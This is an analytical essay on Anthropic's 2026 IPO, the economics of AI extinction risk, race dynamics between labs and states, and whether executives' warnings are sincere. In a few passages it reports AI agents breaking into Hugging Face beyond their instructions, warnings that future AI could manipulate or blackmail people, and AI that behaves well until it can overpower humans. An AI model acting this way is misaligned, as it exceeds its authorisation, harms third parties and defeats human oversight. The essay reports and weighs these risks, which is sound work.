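Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and trading began the next day. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. Anthropic receives about $79.4 billion of this, plus $26 billion from the private deal with its suppliers.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic's share sale a record, comparing it with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's total later rose to $85.7 billion because its banks used an option to sell more shares. Anthropic's banks have a similar option, which would bring Anthropic's total to $93.5 billion.

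Anthropic's shares were offered at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' share options. They opened at $111.50, which raised the value to about $2 trillion, but ended the day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The $2 trillion figure in many headlines was therefore accurate for only part of that day.

Investors' enthusiasm is poor evidence that they think extinction is unlikely. Mowshowitz notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The same is true of any other investment, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has no financial reason to prefer another company's shares. She might instead save less and spend more now. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if many people did this, interest rates would rise,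 so interest rates should be a better measure of investors' fears than AI companies' share prices.

New shareholders will have little influence over how Anthropic handles the danger. Its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, though Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule it. Public shareholders therefore can't force Amodei to put either profits or safety first.

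On the day trading began, Amodei promised in a public message to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe. He added that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This promise is stronger than the one Mowshowitz found in the prospectus because it does not depend on what other companies do. But it is hard to enforce, because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough.

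### What OpenAI has filed

OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June 2026, but it has not published a prospectus or sold shares to the public, so outsiders cannot compare its description of the risks with Anthropic's. In September, when both documents were still secret, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried writing its own version of the risk factor, and called the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy".

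Reports differ on why OpenAI delayed its IPO. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported at the end of September that Altman had signalled the company would not go ahead amid growing safety risks. But in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) had reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. Both reasons could be true, since OpenAI would have had trouble getting a good price just after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

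On 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI now expected to list its shares in the first half of 2027. In the meantime it was trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had expected. The new valuation would still be almost 50% higher than March's.

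## Why do people build a technology that they say could kill everyone?

Some critics doubt that the executives who warn of extinction believe what they say. Even if the executives do, they still have to explain why they keep building AI. Their essays and company documents give four main reasons: the benefits are worth the risk, researchers can only learn to make AI safe by studying the most capable models, somebody less careful would build it anyway, and an authoritarian state might otherwise build it first.

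Curing diseases would be a reason to build AI even if nobody else were building it. Getting ahead of a careless rival is a reason only while such rivals exist, so anyone who relies on that reason should be happy to stop if everybody else did.

### Curing diseases

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects aligned AI to bring new therapies and material abundance, according to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*.

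These benefits could be enormous, but they are a better argument for building AI eventually than for building it quickly. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Each extra percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million more deaths on average, counting only people alive now. A one-year delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

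Amodei thinks care can greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. This view is hopeful, but it makes haste harder to defend, because waiting could allow more care, whereas it would achieve nothing if the chance of disaster were fixed.

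### How much risk the benefits could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to work out how large a gamble would be worth taking. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that has to decide for how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, so it ends up e^(gT) times as high as it started. Each year also brings a risk δ that everyone dies, so the society survives with probability e^(−δT). It does best to keep going until

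value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of an extra year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, who consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at around $250,000. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The right side is then 10, so the society should use AI until the value of life has risen from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use AI at all. Jones says he made up both risks, but they show that the decision to use AI can depend on a difference that no expert can measure.

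How rich people must become before the value of life reaches 10 depends on their risk aversion, which economists write as γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. The society should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, extra consumption loses value much faster, and the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a risk of about 4%. At γ = 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a risk of 2%.

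In a second model, the society either takes the whole risk at once or never uses AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that Jones finds worth taking. "Longer lives" means AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
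| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, even unlimited wealth would add little to the value of life, so it justifies little risk. Jones's figures imply that if life today scores 6, infinite consumption would raise the score only to 7. Someone offered a gamble between 7 and nothing in place of a certain 6 should accept up to a one-in-seven chance of nothing, or about 14%. The acceptable risk is half that because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of the same gain without AI.

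Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than wealth does. The typical AI researcher in the surveys by AI Impacts put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% or 10%. At γ = 2, even a 5% risk is slightly too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but both estimates are well below the 29% that would be acceptable if people also lived twice as long. Amodei is therefore right to talk more about medicine than about wealth.

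But the high figures assume that the death rate would never fall without AI. This favours AI, because if ordinary medicine reached the same life expectancy a century later, AI would only bring the gain forward. The assumption matters even more when Jones gives future generations more weight. With unlimited consumption and γ = 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does, because every later generation also gets the extra years.

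Jones points out two other omissions. The society in his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would think extinction much worse. It also has no option to delay AI until it is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post for non-economists, adds the option to pause, and its calculations, corrected in August 2025, show that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

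### Learning from the most capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company exists largely to do safety research on frontier models. It argues that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods don't work on small models at all. It adds that researchers need to see how a method performs as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models will prove it.

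OpenAI made a related argument for releasing models to the public in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). The company said it wanted to learn from less powerful versions of the technology so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right".

The events of 2026 support part of this. Researchers learned things from the agents that broke into Hugging Face that they could not have learned from a 2022 chatbot. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, and he compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology with bacteria.

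But the same argument is now a reason to slow down. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If researchers have years of work to do on the models they already have, they don't need more capable ones yet. Outside evaluators can also do a lot of this research without building a frontier model, if a company gives them enough access.

Learning from mistakes also works only if people survive them. A psychologist writing in Down To Earth compares OpenAI's strategy to going as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can notice problems in a weak model and fix them before it builds a strong one. But the strategy offers no protection against a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to overpower people.

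Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety research on frontier models could speed up dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. But in 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. A company that needs frontier models for its research and customers to pay for them will find it hard to keep its models behind its competitors'.

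### Better us than them

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI, which the two men founded with others that year, now has rivals started by its former leaders: Amodei's Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. People who thought they could build AI more responsibly than the existing companies have repeatedly started new competitors.

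Whether a careful newcomer makes the world safer depends partly on how its rivals react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one company is building superintelligence, and it has a 20% chance of causing extinction. A more careful company, whose system would carry a 15% risk, is considering entering. If it does, each company is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system built affects the risk of extinction.

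If the rival doesn't change its behaviour, the total risk falls to 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 20% = 17.5%. But the rival may cut corners once it has a competitor. Entry lowers the total risk only if the rival's new risk stays below 25%, because at 25% the total is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25% = 20%, the same as without entry.

| Rival's risk once it has a competitor | Total risk | Compared with the rival alone |
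| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 15.5% | Lower |
| 20% | 17.5% | Lower |
| 25% | 20% | The same |
| 30% | 22.5% | Higher |

Competition may make the newcomer less careful too. If its own risk rises to 18%, the rival's must stay below 22% for entry to reduce the overall risk. The newcomer might also lead less often than it expects. If it leads only a quarter of the time, with its risk still at 15%, the rival's risk must stay below about 21.7%.

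Amodei hopes Anthropic can lower its rivals' risk, as in the table's top row, by starting what he calls a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Altman's promise in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators is a public example of a rival agreeing to adopt one of Anthropic's practices.

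There is also evidence that competition makes rivals hurry. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, Satya Nadella said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Amodei writes that a leading company can raise its rivals' standards more effectively, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Nobody can measure r, so no one can say with confidence whether Anthropic's existence has raised or lowered the risk. Recruitment stories show that rivals copied some practices, but not that this improved the safety of their models more than competition reduced it. If earlier founders were as careful as they believed, the world already has a careful competitor, so each later company has a weaker case for entering.

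### How a race raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how teams could end up taking risks that none of them wants. In its model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

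A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same level of safety, s. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, or s × e/μ = 1/n. That gives s = μ/(e × n), or complete safety if the result is more than 1.

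With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is behind, or that it is ahead with a rival close behind.

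AI companies publish their test results, so they are closer to the informed teams. But secrecy might not help, because companies that hide everything from one another can't easily reach an agreement. Outside evaluators might be able to confirm that a company follows its safety rules without telling its rivals how capable its models are.

The percentages are not estimates of the real danger, because the model assumes one race with one winner, no government, and no way to improve safety except by slowing down. Zuckerberg argues that companies already have a strong incentive to be careful because they face liability if their models cause harm (Cyprus Mail). He is right about ordinary accidents, but the threat of a lawsuit would not give anyone another reason to avoid extinction.

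A simple example shows why fear of extinction might not stop two companies from racing. Suppose each company values winning at 100, sharing the lead at 70, losing at 40 and extinction at 0. The chance of extinction is 10% if both slow down, 30% if only one races and 40% if both race. A company that races alone wins unless everyone dies, so the expected value of racing alone is 0.7 × 100 = 70.

| | B slows down | B races |
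| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A gets 63, B gets 63 | A gets 28, B gets 70 |
| A races | A gets 70, B gets 28 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

If B slows down, A gets 70 by racing and 63 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 42 by racing and 28 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 42 each, although each would get 63 if both slowed down, and the chance that everyone dies is 40% instead of 10%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

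Now suppose the companies care less about beating each other, and value winning at 85 and losing at 55. Racing against a rival that slows down is now worth 59.5, less than the 63 each company gets if both slow down, so each will slow down if it is sure the other will too. If it expects the other to race, it will still race, because racing is worth 42 and slowing down only 38.5. Companies in this position need a reliable way to check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need somebody to punish those who break the agreement, because each company does better by breaking it.

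Pachocki's position fits either case. He wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). The Tribune reports that he said OpenAI would hold back further scaling alone if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". Real companies can also respond to their rivals' earlier moves, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round of the game.

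### A rival state

Amodei writes that pausing AI development is undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He listed AI companies themselves as the next source of risk.

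The argument that America should race against China is mainly about dictatorship. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, it would make no difference which country had built it. Someone who wants America to race therefore has to compare the risk of extinction with the risk of dictatorship. Suppose racing raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 10% but cuts the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship from 30% to 15%. Racing then adds five percentage points of extinction risk and removes fifteen points of dictatorship risk, so it is worthwhile only if such a dictatorship would be at least a third as bad as extinction.

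The argument also assumes that slowing down would lose the race, but whether it would depends on the size of the lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's slowdown to threaten Western dominance. If so, American companies could give up part of their lead to work on safety. Amodei wants to protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and making models harder to steal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The risk of theft is also a reason for caution, because the sooner American companies train a model, the sooner China could steal it.

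Neither government was impressed at first. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American hegemony. A proposal that asks China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips would understandably look to Beijing like a request to stay behind. Each side can point to the other's attitude as a reason not to slow down.

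People may also keep building after a rival has dropped out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to build the first atomic bomb because he feared Germany would get one. He left in late 1944, when he learned Germany had given up its attempt. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, some for other reasons, including the war with Japan. An executive who says he is racing only because of China should be able to say how far behind China would have to be before he stopped.

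### People who never agreed to the risk

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares AI companies to a neighbour who does chemistry experiments in his flat and tells you that the latest one might help to cure cancer but might also blow up the building. You would be right to call the police even if you suspected his calculations were wrong. The article is sceptical that AI will kill everyone, but it criticises people who believe it might for exposing everyone else to the danger.

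Governments let people impose small risks on others without their consent, such as by flying airliners over houses or opening power stations, but they limit these risks. Britain's safety regulator, for example, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as about the most that an industrial plant may impose on members of the public. Evan Hubinger estimates the extinction risk at about 1% a year, a hundred times that limit, and a government would close a chemical plant whose own engineers gave a similar estimate.

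Amodei could reply that people with incurable diseases haven't consented to a delay either. This is a serious point, since some of them will die waiting. But it supports letting the public, rather than a company that profits from building AI, choose between the two dangers. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say, and in Quinnipiac University's September poll most Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

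If recklessness depends on what people believe about the danger, then an executive who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster is more to blame than a sceptic who builds the same system. That would reward executives for avoiding the subject. The best answer to this problem is probably that anyone who builds something so powerful has a duty to find out how dangerous it is, so ignorance is not much of an excuse.

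Everyone shares the risk of extinction equally, but the gains go first to founders, employees and investors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and about to sell its shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, and so does not want the industry to regulate itself.

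Greed is only part of the explanation. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In Jones's model, rich people are less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher consumption, because the extra consumption benefits them less. A billionaire who takes the risk anyway presumably wants something else, such as longer life, influence, or the satisfaction of having done the work.

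The uneven gains from AI weaken the case for taking the risk on other people's behalf. Jones assumes everyone gets richer together. Someone who loses her job to AI and owns no shares might get none of the benefit for years, so she should accept less risk than he calculates.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to find an argument convincing because one wants its conclusion to be true, and it doesn't require dishonesty. In the worked example above, the 15% risk is the careful newcomer's own estimate, and every company has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one. Drivers make the same mistake. In a 1981 study by psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of American participants put themselves in the safer half of drivers.

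A 1995 experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues shows that a person's position can affect their judgement. Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When they knew which side they were on before they read the evidence, their predictions differed by about $18,500 on average, out of a claim of $100,000. When they found out only afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. An AI executive may have billions of dollars at stake, as well as a reputation and years of work, compared with a few dollars for the students.

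Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI executives, so the evidence about them is indirect. The researcher Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found Anthropic's 2023 account of its strategy unpersuasive, partly because it did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, which all favour going faster. Quartz similarly pointed out that Anthropic is caught in the trap Amodei warned of in his January 2026 essay, in which the trillions of dollars at stake make AI hard to restrain.

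*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response to OpenAI's 2023 document, imagines an oil company that promises to act responsibly once climate change becomes a crisis. Its managers might be sincere and still never find the evidence convincing enough to stop pumping oil. Amodei has made a promise open to the same doubt. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop", but he does not say there what would convince the company. In 2023 Anthropic warned that signs of the worst case might be "sudden and hard to spot".

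Some evidence counts against motivated reasoning as an explanation. It should make AI executives deny that AI is dangerous, as tobacco executives denied that smoking caused cancer, but these executives say that AI is dangerous. Amodei also changed his mind about slowing down when new evidence appeared, although a slowdown could cost Anthropic money. The bias may affect a later step in their reasoning, by making the danger seem a stronger reason to build AI themselves than it is.

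People who build AI could even be exaggerating its danger. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that working on AI might have biased it towards expecting rapid progress and enormous effects. People like to think that their work is important, and believing that AI could end the world makes working on it seem more important.

The builders' reasons may still be right, since an executive can have a selfish motive for believing a true argument. But that motive makes his confidence in his own carefulness weak evidence, so someone without shares in the company should check how careful he is.

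### Whether to stay or leave

Employees face a smaller version of the same choice. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a choice in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Someone who cares only about results should apparently tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored the importance of George himself making the weapons.

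Many people who stay at AI companies, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, accept the argument about results. The psychologist in Down To Earth takes the resignations seriously but expects companies to replace people who quit over safety. If the replacements care less about the danger, the company may become more reckless.

The argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. An alignment researcher who leaves takes away work that might prevent a disaster. Coxon did pretraining research, which makes models more capable, so even a small delay while his employer replaced him would have slowed the race slightly. Safety work can also speed up the race by making models easier to sell, and respected safety researchers reassure customers and recruits. *What could be more topical on the EAF* advises employees and applicants to treat Anthropic as an ordinary company racing to improve its models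 rather than as a safety organisation.

Leaving does more good if people notice, as they did with Coxon but hardly at all with Joe Benton. Staying can give a warning more weight, as it did for Hubinger. Employees who remain also learn things that outsiders can't, though the public benefits only if those employees are free to talk about them.

The problem with staying is that there is nearly always a reason to stay a little longer. Each model will be more dangerous than the last, so a careful employee will seem more necessary each time, and her shares will probably be worth more too. A worried employee could decide in advance what would make her leave, and tell a friend who doesn't work there. For example, she might decide to leave if the company trains a model that its safety team asked it not to train.

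## Are the warnings a sales pitch or a bid to shape regulation?

AI executives could have a commercial reason to say that their products might kill everyone. Investors may conclude that anything so dangerous must be very powerful, and governments may respond with rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics on the left and the right have accused AI companies of exploiting both reactions. The accusations could be true even if AI is as dangerous as the companies say.

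### Danger as an advertisement

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings help to sell AI. He says AI companies have spent enormous sums on a business that is still speculative, so they need people to believe that they are building the most powerful technology in history. He jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He does not accuse anyone of lying, but he thinks Coxon and Amodei help to sell AI whether they intend to or not.

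Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had earlier described "criti-hype", an idea Vice discussed in relation to AI. For example, a critic who complains that AI will soon outwit every government has accepted a salesman's claim about what AI can do, and disagrees only about whether it is good. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) calls fear of superintelligence a "canonical example" of criti-hype. The complaint is fair when people repeat companies' claims without checking them, but it applies less well to researchers who did check, such as the team at RAND.

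John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks OpenAI has deliberately used warnings about its technology to promote it since 2019. That year it released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce misleading text. Thickstun told Hindustan Times, in *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, that OpenAI explicitly calls its technology dangerous but implicitly presents it as powerful, worth large investments and deserving of "privileged regulatory status". He was commenting on OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, and he considered that account mainly a public relations story.

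The attack is a poor example of his point. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it. The attack was also an odd thing to advertise, because a company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions as well as be capable.

Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't use extinction to sell AI to ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they emphasised efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. The marketing explanation is therefore more plausible for investors, who may care more about what AI could become than what it does for them today. Fear can also help companies recruit, since some researchers join Anthropic to make AI safer.

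### Rules that rivals can't afford

Companies sometimes lobby for regulation of their own products. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* gives the example of Philip Morris, which supported a tobacco law that restricted cigarette advertising. The restrictions hurt newcomers more than Philip Morris, which already had about half of the American market. The article draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. But cigarettes do kill people, so a company's support for a self-serving rule is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

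A week after the 2023 Statement, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) published an essay that rejected the idea that software could come to life and murder people. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he divided people who spread the alarm into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The names come from Prohibition, when American Baptists opposed alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers made money because it was illegal. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while his bootleggers are executives who would profit if new rules kept competitors out.

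That October, Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, according to Futurism. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he also blamed a "superiority complex" among companies that trusted only themselves to build AI safely.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according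 to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI firms generally of using unproven warnings to justify restricting smaller rivals.

Some of the accusers have commercial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun objected to rules that might have stopped it from doing so. People could also make money by preventing regulation. Their interests don't make the accusers wrong, but they are a reason to examine how the warnings could benefit AI companies instead of trusting either side's account of its motives.

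Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) explains how rules can block newcomers. Complying with a rule costs a small company about as much as a large one, so OpenAI can pay for a building full of lawyers and "three guys in a garage cannot". Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but a start-up with revenue of $2 million would have to close. Whether a rule blocks newcomers therefore depends on which companies it covers. If the law exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing, and the smallest company covered would pay 1% of its revenue.

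Doctorow describes a different benefit that even large companies could get from slowing one another down. Customers can switch between chatbots easily, so when one company releases a better model, its rivals have to spend heavily to catch up. An agreement to stop competing would save them all money, but it would normally break competition law, and Chinese companies could use the time to overtake them. Doctorow thinks fear of superintelligence could persuade the American government to solve both problems.

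This is the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as a safety race, with profits at stake instead of survival. Executives who fear extinction and executives who want a cartel could therefore propose the same agreement. One way to tell them apart is to ask what they would do with the money they saved, and whether outsiders could check.

In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Matt Stoller (2026) is more concerned about who writes the rules. He points out that people raised the alarm shortly before an Anthropic share sale that would make them very rich. But Coxon had left before he received any Anthropic shares, and Altman said on the day of Amodei's essay that an OpenAI share sale would be "ill-advised" at that time. The timing fits a financial motive better for Anthropic than for OpenAI, though July's cyberattack would explain the September alarm equally well.

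### Warnings from before they had a product

Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, tested the accusation by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said. He reasoned that they should all have been talking about extinction if doing so were good for business. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms when he wrote in December 2024, but he found that Musk was the only current leader of a large technology company who had explicitly said AI might end humanity.

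The others mostly dismissed the danger or didn't mention it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical." Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, and Tim Cook of Apple asked for regulation without answering a question about extinction. According to a book that Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

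Lovely's survey is good evidence against a plan by the whole industry, but weaker evidence about any one company. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers whether or not anybody builds a superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to pay for years of losses, so they had more to gain from saying that AI would become enormously powerful.

Lovely's evidence about timing is better. Altman and Musk warned of extinction before they founded OpenAI. As OpenAI grew and needed far more money, Altman became more reassuring. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay he did not mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay about AI's benefits. Lovely thinks that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators made both men more cautious in what they said, which is the opposite of what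 should have happened if the warnings were a sales pitch.

Amodei's alarm in September 2026, two months before his company's share sale, fits Lovely's pattern less well. The summer's break-ins are an obvious innocent explanation for his alarm. Still, the louder warnings of 2026 did not stop Anthropic from raising a record amount, which counts against using the quiet years as evidence of commercial pressure.

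Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings are sincere, with evidence that is harder to dismiss. On 27 October 2013, Amodei, who did not work for a technology company at the time, took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped companies building AI could cooperate on safety as more of them joined the race.

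That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body, to prevent a catastrophic race. He later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Hedley was recalling a dispute from years earlier, but his proposal, made long before Amodei had a company to sell shares in, is much like the one in Amodei's 2026 essay.

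Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and cites the AI Impacts survey. The survey can't show that they are equally worried, because it did not compare outsiders with employees. It does show that concern is common among researchers whose income does not depend on Anthropic's share price. Executives therefore did not invent the fear, though they could still exaggerate it.

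### What each explanation predicts

The accusations are easier to check separately, because a company that wants to keep start-ups out would likely support different laws from one that only wants to choose its own regulator.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Companies warn most when they need money, and emphasise power over disobedience | Warnings that drive away customers or investors |
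| Keeping rivals out | Large companies support costly rules that also apply to small ones | Large companies oppose such rules or ask to exempt start-ups |
| Choosing their own regulator | Companies support regulation in general but resist laws they can't shape | Companies accept strict rules that outsiders wrote |
| Sincere fear | Executives express the same fear in private, and support rules that cost them money | Private indifference, or lobbying against rules that would reduce the danger |

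An executive may also be sincerely afraid and know that his fear is useful to his company. This explanation is the hardest to test because it fits almost anything he might do, unless he privately disbelieves the warnings.

### What the founders wrote in private

Private messages are often better evidence than speeches because the writers did not expect the public to read them. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many messages from the company's early years. He accused its leaders of breaking a promise to run it as a non-profit for the good of humanity. In May 2026 the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so it never decided whether the founders had been sincere. The judge had also made clear that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)).

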